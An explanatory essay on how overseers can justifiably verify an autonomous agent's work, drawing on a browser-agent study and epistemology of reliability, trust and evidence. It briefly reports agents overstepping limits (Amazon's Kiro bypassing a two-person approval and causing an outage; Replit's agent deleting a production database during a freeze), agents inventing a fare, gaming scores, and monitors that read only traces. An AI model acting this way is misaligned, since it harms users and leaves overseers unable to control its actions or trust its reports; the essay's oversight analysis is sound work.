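# How humans can justifiably verify that an autonomous agent acted correctly

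## What has to be true for an agent to have acted correctly

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by acting on software or on the world, without a person choosing each step. Coding agents write and run programs, research agents search the web and compile reports, and computer-use agents operate a browser by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language and later receives a result. An overseer is anyone who then has to judge whether the agent acted correctly, such as the person who gave it the task, a reviewer or an auditor.

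The overseer usually has the agent's final answer and a trace, which is the record of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots that the interface displays. Whether these are good grounds for believing that the agent acted correctly depends on what "correctly" covers beyond the answer itself.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research, to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans to visit four times in a year. The agent visits some web pages and returns a figure in dollars.

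The calculation is short:

saving = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄) − P

Here T₁ to T₄ are the prices of admitting the whole family on each of the four visits, and P is the price of the passes. The inputs are hard to get right. The aquarium's prices vary by day, so the T terms depend on when the family goes. Washington residents can claim a separate price by ticking a box. In six of twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the child admission price and used an estimate, and most attempts ended with a wrong figure. Overestimating that price by five dollars overstates the saving by twenty dollars, because the family pays it four times.

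For the agent to have acted correctly, five things have to hold, and different evidence bears on each.

| What must hold | In the aquarium task | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is right | The figure matches the real difference in price | The aquarium's own prices and a fresh calculation |
| The agent understood the request | It compared the right passes and tickets, for these four people | What the user meant |
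| The unstated choices were acceptable | Residency, the days of the visits, the estimated child fare | A list of the choices, and the user's circumstances and preferences |
| The agent stayed within its authority | It looked up prices and did not buy anything | The permissions the user gave, and the actions the agent took |
| Nothing else changed | No order, new account or altered file remains | The accounts and files before and after the run |

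Whether the outcome is correct has no definite answer until someone has settled the choices the task left unstated, even though the outcome looks like the easiest item to check. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted to calculate with the average price, another with the highest, and the third with weekend prices only. All three calculations are sensible, but they give different savings, and facts about the aquarium can't settle which is right.

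When a request doesn't say whether a family lives in Washington, the agent assumes an answer anyway, sometimes for a reason unrelated to the family. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI consistently assumed the user was a Washington resident for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, but not for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. The assumption seems to have followed the layout of the website. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for agents, can have the same bias. In a question about shipping prices from AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, the official answer is for a non-residential address, apparently because choosing a residential one takes an extra tick. An agent can get full marks on such a question and still give the wrong price to someone shipping to their home.

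The agent's record does not establish what the user wanted. It can contain the request and the agent's interpretation of it, but that interpretation is in doubt. People also leave out context that they do not think to mention, and they change their minds. Several participants revised their goal after seeing a partial result, for instance by ordering more food once the menu was on the screen. Users who oversee their own tasks know what they wanted, but an auditor who arrives a month later has to find out another way, probably by asking them.

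An agent that can solve hard problems may still misunderstand the request. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi judged that a new OpenAI model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement, but a test of problem-solving alone would miss such a failure.

Authority and side effects matter much more once an agent can do more than read web pages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented incidents with deployed agents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It was working with an engineer's high-level permissions, skipped the rule that two people must approve any change to a live system, and caused an outage of about thirteen hours in a cloud service in mainland China. Even a perfect fix to the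 bug would not have made those actions correct. In another, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, then accurately reported that it had done so without permission.

It is hard to show that nothing else changed, because the overseer would have to compare everything the agent could reach before and after it acted. That can include systems used by people who never dealt with the agent, like those cut off by the Kiro outage. There is far less to compare if the agent can open web pages but has no payment card and no access to the family's files.

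### Approving, verifying and being sure

Approving something means permitting or accepting it, whereas verifying it means finding out whether it is true. Interfaces for agents often combine the two. Magentic-UI, like several other systems, stops and asks the user before it takes an irreversible step. Suppose the agent concludes that passes are cheaper and proposes to buy them, and the user clicks "yes". The click authorizes the purchase, but the agent could still be wrong about the price.

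A user can also accept a result that is not correct. One participant had asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, saw that the agent had returned five of six, and decided that five was probably good enough. Accepting a result without checking it is more worrying, because it can lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the scrutiny they were supposed to provide, and their own collection contains failures that an approval step would miss.

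An overseer can be confident in a belief without being justified in holding it. A belief is justified when it is held on grounds that make it likely to be true. Suppose the agent sets the child fare too high and the adult fare too low, and the two errors cancel, so the total is correct. An overseer who confidently believes the total because the answer is neatly laid out has a true belief, but the layout has nothing to do with the aquarium's prices. On the next task, a neat layout could just as easily lead the overseer to believe a wrong answer. Philosophers disagree about exactly what justification requires, but hardly any would call this belief justified.

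The overseer needs a diagnostic check, meaning one whose result would probably have been different if the agent had made the error in question. Redoing the multiplication can catch a slip in arithmetic but not a made-up child fare. Opening the aquarium's price page can catch the made-up fare, but the overseer can't tell from it whether the agent should have used the resident price without also knowing where the family lives. A report that the work was checked is therefore incomplete unless it says which errors the check could have caught.

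The invented fare is a silent defect, an error that leaves the visible signs of success intact. The answer has the right form, the sum adds up, and the agent did visit a page about tickets. The usual equivalent in software is a faulty program that passes its tests.

### Where the evidence can come from

An overseer can look in three places: at the world, at the agent's own record, and at how the agent has done before.

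The world state is how things actually stand after the agent has acted, such as the contents of a file, an order or a database, as opposed to what the agent reports. A participant ordering pizza through Magentic-UI added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant could have found the error by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

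Direct inspection has limits. Prices change, so the overseer may not see the same page the agent saw. The overseer also can't tell from a correct final state how the agent reached it, or whether it exceeded its permissions along the way. And some requests can't be checked by looking in one place. To confirm that a list of recipes is complete, for example, the overseer has to search the site again.

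The agent's record fills some of these gaps. It may be the only place where an overseer can learn that the child fare was an estimate, or that the agent took its prices from somewhere other than the aquarium's official site. Screenshots in the record are better evidence than the agent's stated reasons. A screenshot captures what was on the page, while a stated reason is more text from the system being checked, and may be plausible without being a faithful explanation of what produced the output. The record is also weak on what the agent failed to do, because a log of the steps taken has no entry for a skipped step. When Magentic-UI missed recipes, for example, it was usually because it had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the heading was in view.

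Some systems add a monitor, a second program or model that reads the agent's work and flags what a person should check. A monitor can read far more text than a person can. But a monitor that read only the trace would also have found three items in the pizza order.

Past performance is a different kind of evidence because it concerns the system rather than the particular run the overseer is checking. A reliability indicator is evidence that a system usually gets things right, drawn from sources other than its inner workings, such as tests, maintenance or expert practice. People rely on lifts and thermometers on this basis without inspecting them each time. An agent's reliability varies widely by task, so its record on one task can be a poor guide to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents completed on their own 79% of OpenAI researchers' tasks in monitoring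 model training, 35% in launching it, and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 with tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a success rate near one half can therefore be almost certain to succeed on many tasks and almost certain to fail on many others, and the overseer does not know which are which. Verifying one run also gives only limited evidence that the next will be correct. For example, a Washington family that checked the agent's answer about the Children's Museum would have found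 the resident assumption correct, and might reasonably have expected the same at the aquarium.

Every success rate also depends on earlier verification, since somebody had to judge the earlier runs. METR can judge its runs because its tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can score. Software and human reviewers still check the runs for cases where the agent gamed the scoring. METR also found that measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than a program scoring it. The aquarium question, with its unstated choices, is closer to work that people judge as a whole. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes a similar problem inside companies, where assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

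### Why overseers cannot read everything

People usually can't check the tasks they now delegate by going through the whole trace and repeating whatever seems doubtful. This is possible for the aquarium question, though tedious.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which its statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts this at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the second figure is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. On May 8, 2026, METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that is at the limit of what the test can measure. METR noted at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with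 its current tasks.

There are reasons to think these numbers are too high. A note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has since moved to harder evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. Naam goes furthest, arguing in *The Most Important Charts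 in AI are Wrong* that, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, the real tasks agents can handle are far shorter than the benchmark figures suggest.

Naam's correction does not solve the overseer's problem. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An overseer who checks such a task by repeating it spends most of a working day and saves no time by using the agent. Reading the trace may be quicker, since a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not the length of its trace, but most of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants found the traces of much smaller tasks verbose or repetitive. Many also wanted to do other work while the agent ran, so they would have to review a long trace without having followed the task.

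People oversee AI systems in the hope of complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. An overseer who accepts everything the agent does adds nothing, and there is no point in delegating if the overseer redoes all the work. On a task of several hours, the overseer can therefore make only a few checks and will leave most of the trace unread.

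## Theories of knowledge: what would justify believing the agent

An overseer who hasn't read most of an agent's trace can't justify believing the result by having followed how the agent reached it. Scientists had already faced this problem with computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that the case for believing the result depends on.

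Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps of a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, for example because the computer discards them as it runs, or may have access but not enough time to check them all. An agent's trace gives the overseer access to its actions, but on a long task the overseer won't have time to check every one. The trace also leaves out the computation inside the language model that chose each click. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque when no human could know all its relevant elements, and he thinks most processes in computational science are opaque in this sense. If justification required checking every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

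### Two accounts of justification

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out two accounts of what could justify belief in the output of an opaque algorithm. On the transparency account, a person is justified if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this is how it happened. One of his examples is LIME, a tool that approximates a complicated classifier with a simpler model around a single case. If a classifier concludes that a patient has flu, LIME can identify "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards that conclusion and "no fatigue" as counting against it. An agent's trace similarly gives reasons for what the agent did. A stated reason that is plausible but not faithful would fail the account's second condition, because the overseer would have no good reason to believe that it describes what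 happened.

Durán defends computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, one that produces true outputs most of the time. By "true" he means adequate for the purpose. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, as eyesight does in good light and wishful thinking does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs should be well above half, but the theory leaves the exact threshold vague.

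In its simplest form, reliabilism allows people to be justified in a belief even if they have no idea that the process behind it is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe through this power that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it obvious that this belief is not justified. An overseer who has a reliable agent but has never seen evidence of its reliability is in much the same position. Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism also requires researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking that their method of establishing a system's reliability works. Those reasons rest on further methods, which starts a regress, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends.

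The evidence that a system is reliable consists of reliability indicators, which Durán sorts into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, and also how people built, tested and maintained the system. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, had inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism. All of these indicated that it was unreliable.
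- Scientific practice covers whether the concepts, theories and expert knowledge built into the system suit the question.
- Social construction of reliability covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned. The drug-search system BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team behind the finding accepted limits on when the system's output was reliable.

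Durán had scientific algorithms in mind, but the types of indicator also apply to the aquarium agent. Technical indicators would include its success rate on price lookups. An indicator of the second type would be whether the agent's calculation of "saving" accounts for residents' prices and different ages. Indicators of the third type would include whether people other than the developer have repeated the tests, or whether users' reports of wrong answers lead to corrections.

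### A classifier that was accurate about the wrong thing

Durán's main example shows why he wants more than technical indicators. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.9540 on a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, which Durán reads as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the original photographs.

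Durán argues that this result does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network contained information only about facial features.

The 95% measures how often the network matched the labels on one collection of photographs. The belief in question is about what a person has done, and the 95% does not measure how often the network is right about that. It therefore does not show that the network meets his definition, even though an algorithm that is right 95% of the time does produce true outputs most of the time. An agent's benchmark score can have the same problem, as with the AssistantBench question about shipping prices.

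In Durán's view, transparency does not help with the face classifier either. Even if Wu and Zhang could show exactly which distances between eyes and mouth led to the label "criminal", it would be circular to offer those distances as the reason for believing the label, because they produced it.

The charge is sound against an explanation that only describes how the output came about. A complete and accurate account of how an agent multiplied a made-up fare by four does not make the fare correct. But an explanation can also point the overseer to evidence outside the agent, for instance by naming the web page that a fare came from. It can also provide evidence against the output. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could use an explanation to show that the classifier did not take anything scientifically relevant into account.

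Epistemologists call evidence that removes a belief's justification a defeater. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alice sees a vase that looks red in what seems to be good light, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her eyesight is reliable, but she is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red. Similarly, once an overseer reads in the trace that the agent could not find the child fare and estimated it, they are no longer justified in believing the total, however good the agent's record is.

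Goldman suggested that a belief also loses its justification if the person had available a reliable process that would have led them to give it up. On that condition, an overseer who never opened the trace could still lose justification for their belief because of the line about the estimate. Critics have found counterexamples to Goldman's wording, so this conclusion is not secure, but it suggests that the trace still matters to an overseer who relies entirely on the agent's record.

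### What a good average leaves open

A generally reliable agent can still be wrong in a particular case. Machine learning researchers rely on a model because it did well on test data, but *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that aggregate performance cannot account for unreliability in individual predictions. It proposes checking, for each new input, the training examples that the network represents as similar. If those examples clearly belong to one class, the system may claim to know the answer. Otherwise, it should abstain. The equivalent for an agent would be to check how it did on the tasks most like the current one.

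It is hard to say which tasks those are. Reliabilists call this the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman pressed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In one of their examples, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. The process could count as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree in sunshine, and each type has its own reliability. The aquarium run also belongs to many types. It is a browsing task, a ticket-price lookup, and a lookup where the site hides a price behind a tick box, and the agent might succeed on 90%, 80%, and 50% of these respectively, to use invented numbers.

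Statisticians call this difficulty the reference class problem, and collecting more data does not remove it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that two models can both agree with the observed frequencies in many reference classes and still disagree widely about individual cases.

One reliabilist reply, from James Beebe, is to use the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one where dividing it further makes no statistical difference. "Ticket-price lookups" is too broad by this test, because the tick box matters. Dutant and Olsson object that the method may not always pick out one class, or else may make reliability equivalent to truth. If every relevant difference counts, the class can shrink to this single run, which is either right or wrong.

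Erik Olsson looks instead to the categories that people naturally use, and Martin Jönsson found in experiments that people largely agree on how to describe the way someone reached a belief. This approach may work for human eyesight, but it is less promising for agents. People would naturally describe the aquarium task as looking up a price, and that description covers websites both with and without a tick box.

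Goldman replies that the problem arises everywhere and rarely stops anyone. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, and can tell that she has some reliable technique without being able to describe it. This seems right as long as she keeps taking similar shots, but if she moves to the other end of the court, Henry needs to know what her success depended on. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a problem, because people construct probabilities with models. On this view, there is no single true probability for the overseer to find. The overseer would still have to choose a class and defend the choice, and the sensible choice is probably the narrowest class with enough audited runs.

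Conditions can also change after the record was made. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large to fit in the 16-bit number the software used for it. Similarly, IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. An agent's conditions change whenever its developer replaces the underlying model or a website's layout changes. Durán proposes attaching conditions to each indicator, so that it supports a claim of reliability only in the circumstances for which someone has tested it.

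Humphreys also objected that some errors are too rare to affect the average but too serious to ignore. A face-recognition system may identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. He held that one such error is enough to stop regarding the system as reliable. Durán replies that whether to do so depends on whether the error was random or systematic, and proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to have been random.

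Repeating a run can expose a systematic error that someone has already noticed, but it is much weaker at finding an unnoticed one. A second run of Magentic-UI on the children's museum, for example, would only have repeated the resident assumption. Rerunning is also a poor option when the agent has placed an order or deleted a file. One of Durán's reviewers made a similar point about Ariane 5, and Durán answered that the fault in such cases is an incorrect indicator, which engineers should replace.

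Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions the approach as a whole. He asks how the indicators support a particular output, whether an account of reliability can leave out the system's internal features, and how it can handle opacity about errors. The last question matters to an overseer who has found one mistake and must decide which other runs to distrust. An error rate doesn't help with that decision, but the trace may show that the mistake came from a tick box.

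### Judging the person and the agent together

A recent reply to some of these worries changes what the overseer is supposed to assess. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to a person and an AI system working together under a fixed procedure. They propose complementary performance as one of the technical indicators. On a set of cases with known answers, it requires that

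L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

where L is a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers. If a pair has repeatedly achieved this, its procedure has corrected errors that the person or the AI system would have made alone. An auditor who receives a result that somebody else has approved can use this as evidence that the approval involved some real checking.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that this indicator is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team can do better than an AI system that makes no mistakes, and two poor predictors can be slightly less bad together. Measuring the indicator also requires known answers, so nobody can measure it for the decision at hand. Still, a person and an AI system may be reliable together when the system alone is not. In one example, a student named Jack checks a language model's mathematics against his textbook and often catches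 its mistakes. His classmate Lloyd has some reason, though not a strong one, to accept the answers Jack and the model produced.

They also subtract the cost of the interaction:

net gain = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(team) − λc

Here c is the effort spent, for instance in minutes of checking, and λ is the smallest improvement per minute that an organization considers worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a person alone gets 12% of price comparisons wrong, the agent 20%, and the two together 7%. The improvement over the person alone is 5 percentage points. If checking takes 10 minutes per task and the organization wants at least 0.4 points per minute, the net gain is 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1 point. At 20 minutes it is −3 points, so the checking is no longer worthwhile.

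The proposal includes the overseer's own work in the justification, unlike accounts based on transparency or the agent's success rate. However, its formal version covers prediction tasks with known answers, and many agent tasks have no agreed answer to score against. Experiments have also found complementary performance less often than designers hope.

### What a single check is worth

The overseer can combine the agent's record with evidence about this run by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For a check that the run either passes or fails, a pass changes the odds that the run is correct as follows:

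posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds before the check, and P(pass | wrong) is the probability that a wrong run would pass. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p).

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent gets 80% of ticket-price lookups right, so the prior odds that a run is correct are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The overseer can either redo the multiplication or compare the agent's prices with those on the aquarium's price page. Under either check, 99% of correct runs pass, and the other 1% fail because of the overseer's own mistakes. A fifth of the wrong runs contain an arithmetic error, and the rest contain a wrong price or a wrong assumption. Redoing the multiplication catches only the arithmetic errors, so 80% of wrong runs still pass, compared with 20% when the overseer checks the prices.

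For the multiplication, the posterior odds are 4 × 0.99 / 0.80 = 4.95, which is a probability of about 0.83. For the price page they are 4 × 0.99 / 0.20 = 19.8, or about 0.95. The same results in counts, for 1,000 runs:

| | Redo the multiplication | Compare the fares |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs that pass, out of 800 | 792 | 792 |
| Wrong runs that pass, out of 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Share of passing runs that are correct | 0.83 | 0.95 |
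| Share of failing runs that are correct | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Redoing the multiplication has barely changed the overseer's belief that the run was correct, because the check passes many wrong runs as well as nearly all correct ones. A failed check would be strong evidence of an error. An overseer who is used to seeing the check find real mistakes could easily read too much into a pass.

Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that if the claim had been false, the person would not have believed it. A diagnostic check approximates this in practice. The smaller P(pass | wrong) is, the more likely a mistake would have stopped the overseer from believing the result.

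The choice of reference class affects the result through the prior. If the overseer treats the aquarium run as a lookup with a hidden tick box, where the invented success rate was 50%, the prior odds are 1. Comparing the fares then raises the probability that the run was correct to about 0.83, assuming that this check catches errors equally well in that class. Redoing the multiplication, which is a weaker check, gave about the same probability with the more favourable prior.

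A second check multiplies the odds again only if it can catch errors the first missed. Two independent checks as good as comparing the fares would raise the probability from 0.80 to about 0.99. Looking at the same price page twice would raise it only to about 0.95, the same as looking once.

### What a run of clean audits shows

Audits of earlier runs can supply the prior. Suppose that an overseer checks n runs, drawn independently from the same kind of task, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which

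(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 runs this gives p ≈ 0.01. If the agent got 1% of such tasks wrong, 300 clean runs would happen only about 5% of the time. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor would have noticed any error. If the audit catches only half of them, 300 clean results limit the true error rate to about 2%. If the audit only redoes the multiplication and catches a fifth, the limit is about 5%. The overseer also learns little about other websites from 300 questions about one museum's website, and the old runs become much weaker evidence when the underlying model changes. Even a well-supported limit of 1% may not be good enough, because an agent that handles 10,000 orders a month could get 100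 of them wrong without exceeding it, and Humphreys's objection applies if one of those errors is serious.

An audit that relies on the agent's own reports provides no support for believing the agent. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without any reason to think it works. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and, trusting it, that the tank is full. After enough readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. An overseer who counts a run as a success because the agent reported success is doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one diagnosis of the error, which is that such an investigation could never have counted against the hypothesis. In the formula for a check, every run that the agent reports as successful passes whether it is correct or wrong, so the odds don't change. An overseer who uses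 somebody else's audit has to ask how that person judged the runs, and usually has to take their word for the answer.

### Support that comes only from passing through a tool

Agents often call tools, such as a database query, a calculator or another language model. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, point out that common agent software records every reply as a tool result, which the agent then treats as an observation. They call it "semantic laundering" when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and then appears well supported, although no step added an observation or a validated rule of inference.

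In their example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert" to assess a task. The tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers "High risk", and the agent bases its recommendation on that answer. In the aquarium case, an agent that cannot find the child fare might similarly call a "price expert" that is really another language model, and receive a plausible figure. The call would look like a lookup in the trace, so the overseer would have less reason for suspicion than if the agent had called the figure an estimate.

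Romanchuk and Bondar propose that the software label each tool by what it does. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, read the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should not record as observations.

They compare laundering to the cases Edmund Gettier used in 1963 to show that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Suppose the second model's guess happens to equal the real child fare. The overseer has seen what looks like a price lookup by an agent with a good record, and believes the total, which is correct. That belief is true and, on many accounts, justified, but the evidence for it does not depend on the aquarium's actual prices.

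This kind of mismatch is an accident in Gettier's cases, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that agent software produces it systematically. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) makes the related point that when a model relies on the wrong features, the process itself depends on luck. One well-known image classifier used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. It correctly identified a wolf in the snow, but would probably have called a husky in the snow a wolf too.

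*Semantic Laundering* is a position paper without experiments, so it does not estimate how often agents mislead overseers in this way. Its conclusion that one language model cannot soundly evaluate another, unless the software separates the types of tool, also seems too strong. By the formula for a check, a second model's approval is evidence whenever that model approves correct runs more often than wrong ones, and developers can measure both rates on runs with known answers. The approval is weak evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because the second model would then approve most wrong runs. Labelling the tools does not guarantee a correct answer either. Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme counts a query to a database as an observation even if the database still holds last year's fares, and the family would still get the wrong saving.

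## Philosophy of trust: relying on an agent one cannot check

An overseer who relies on someone else's audit, or on a developer's published success rate, believes something because other people have looked into it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it can be rational and that nobody in a complex society can avoid it. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, though he had none of the evidence himself. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

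On Hardwig's account, person B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B doesn't need to know A's reasons or be able to follow them. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowledge required having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 authors would know their own result.

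A chain of such appeals can be long, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. In the aquarium task, the chain runs from the user to the agent, then to a web page, then to the staff who set the prices. If the agent made up the child fare, the chain stops at the agent, which has no evidence for the figure.

Philosophers dispute whether software can have reasons, but Hardwig's argument can work even if it has none, because B mainly needs good reason to think that A carried out the necessary inquiry. The trace is therefore useful even to an overseer who won't redo the work. For example, a screenshot of the aquarium's price page is evidence that the agent looked in the right place.

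Hardwig also made the stronger claim that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to them. The layperson can raise objections, but only the expert is competent to judge them. The main exception is when there is evidence that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. The rule applies only to matters on which the expert is more competent, so a user has no reason to defer to an agent about where their family lives or what their request meant.

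There are also reasons to doubt that dependence on software is as safe as dependence on people. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, describes four differences:

- A colleague who approves a change can face questions and sanctions. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organization has arranged for someone to be.
- Agents produce work faster than meetings, sign-offs and audits can absorb it.
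- Anyone who can influence what an agent reads, such as a web page or a retrieved document, may be able to steer its conclusions.
- People often say when they are unsure, and their colleagues learn to read the signs. Current AI systems write with almost the same fluency whether or not they have a sound basis.

An organization can reduce some of these problems, for instance by naming a person who is accountable for the agent's approvals. The last problem is harder for a user to handle because it removes a signal people normally use to decide whom to believe.

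### Choosing whom to believe

Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism the previous section described, thought Hardwig had left laypeople to trust experts blindly. In *Experts* (2001), he asked how a layperson could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, and considered five sources of evidence.

The first is the experts' own arguments. A layperson can seldom assess these directly, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treated this as a fallible sign of expertise. He was more wary of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Such answers are even weaker evidence of expertise when they come from a language model.

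Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, recommend questioning AI systems rather than trying to look inside them. They suggest asking what the system would conclude if an assumption changed, and looking for contradictions between its answers. They point out that people can't inspect one another's brains either, and often make up reasons for their own behaviour without realizing it. But they concede that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable. For example, an agent that has the wrong child fare may repeat it consistently. Asking where the fare came from is more useful, because the user can then look it up.

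Goldman's next source is agreement from other experts. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that a second expert does. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second ratio measures how much the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, like a guru's follower, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

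For the same reason, a second model's approval of an agent's work adds little if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that agents trained on overlapping data may converge in their behaviour, and that agents could produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. An agent that finds the same fare on four websites has only one independent source if three of them copied the fourth.

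Appraisals by other experts, including formal qualifications, are also evidence. For agents, the equivalent is an evaluation by an organization such as METR. These evaluations are often narrower than a human qualification, since an agent can do well on one kind of task and badly on a closely related one. They also lengthen Hardwig's chain, because the user now has to judge the evaluator.

Goldman's fourth source is evidence of interests and biases, which he considered relatively easy for laypeople to obtain. He cited a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove bias, since companies might sponsor research on more promising drugs. An agent has no salary, but its developer has an interest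 in publishing good success rates and keeping users satisfied. For example, OpenAI both sells its agents and reports how often they complete its researchers' tasks.

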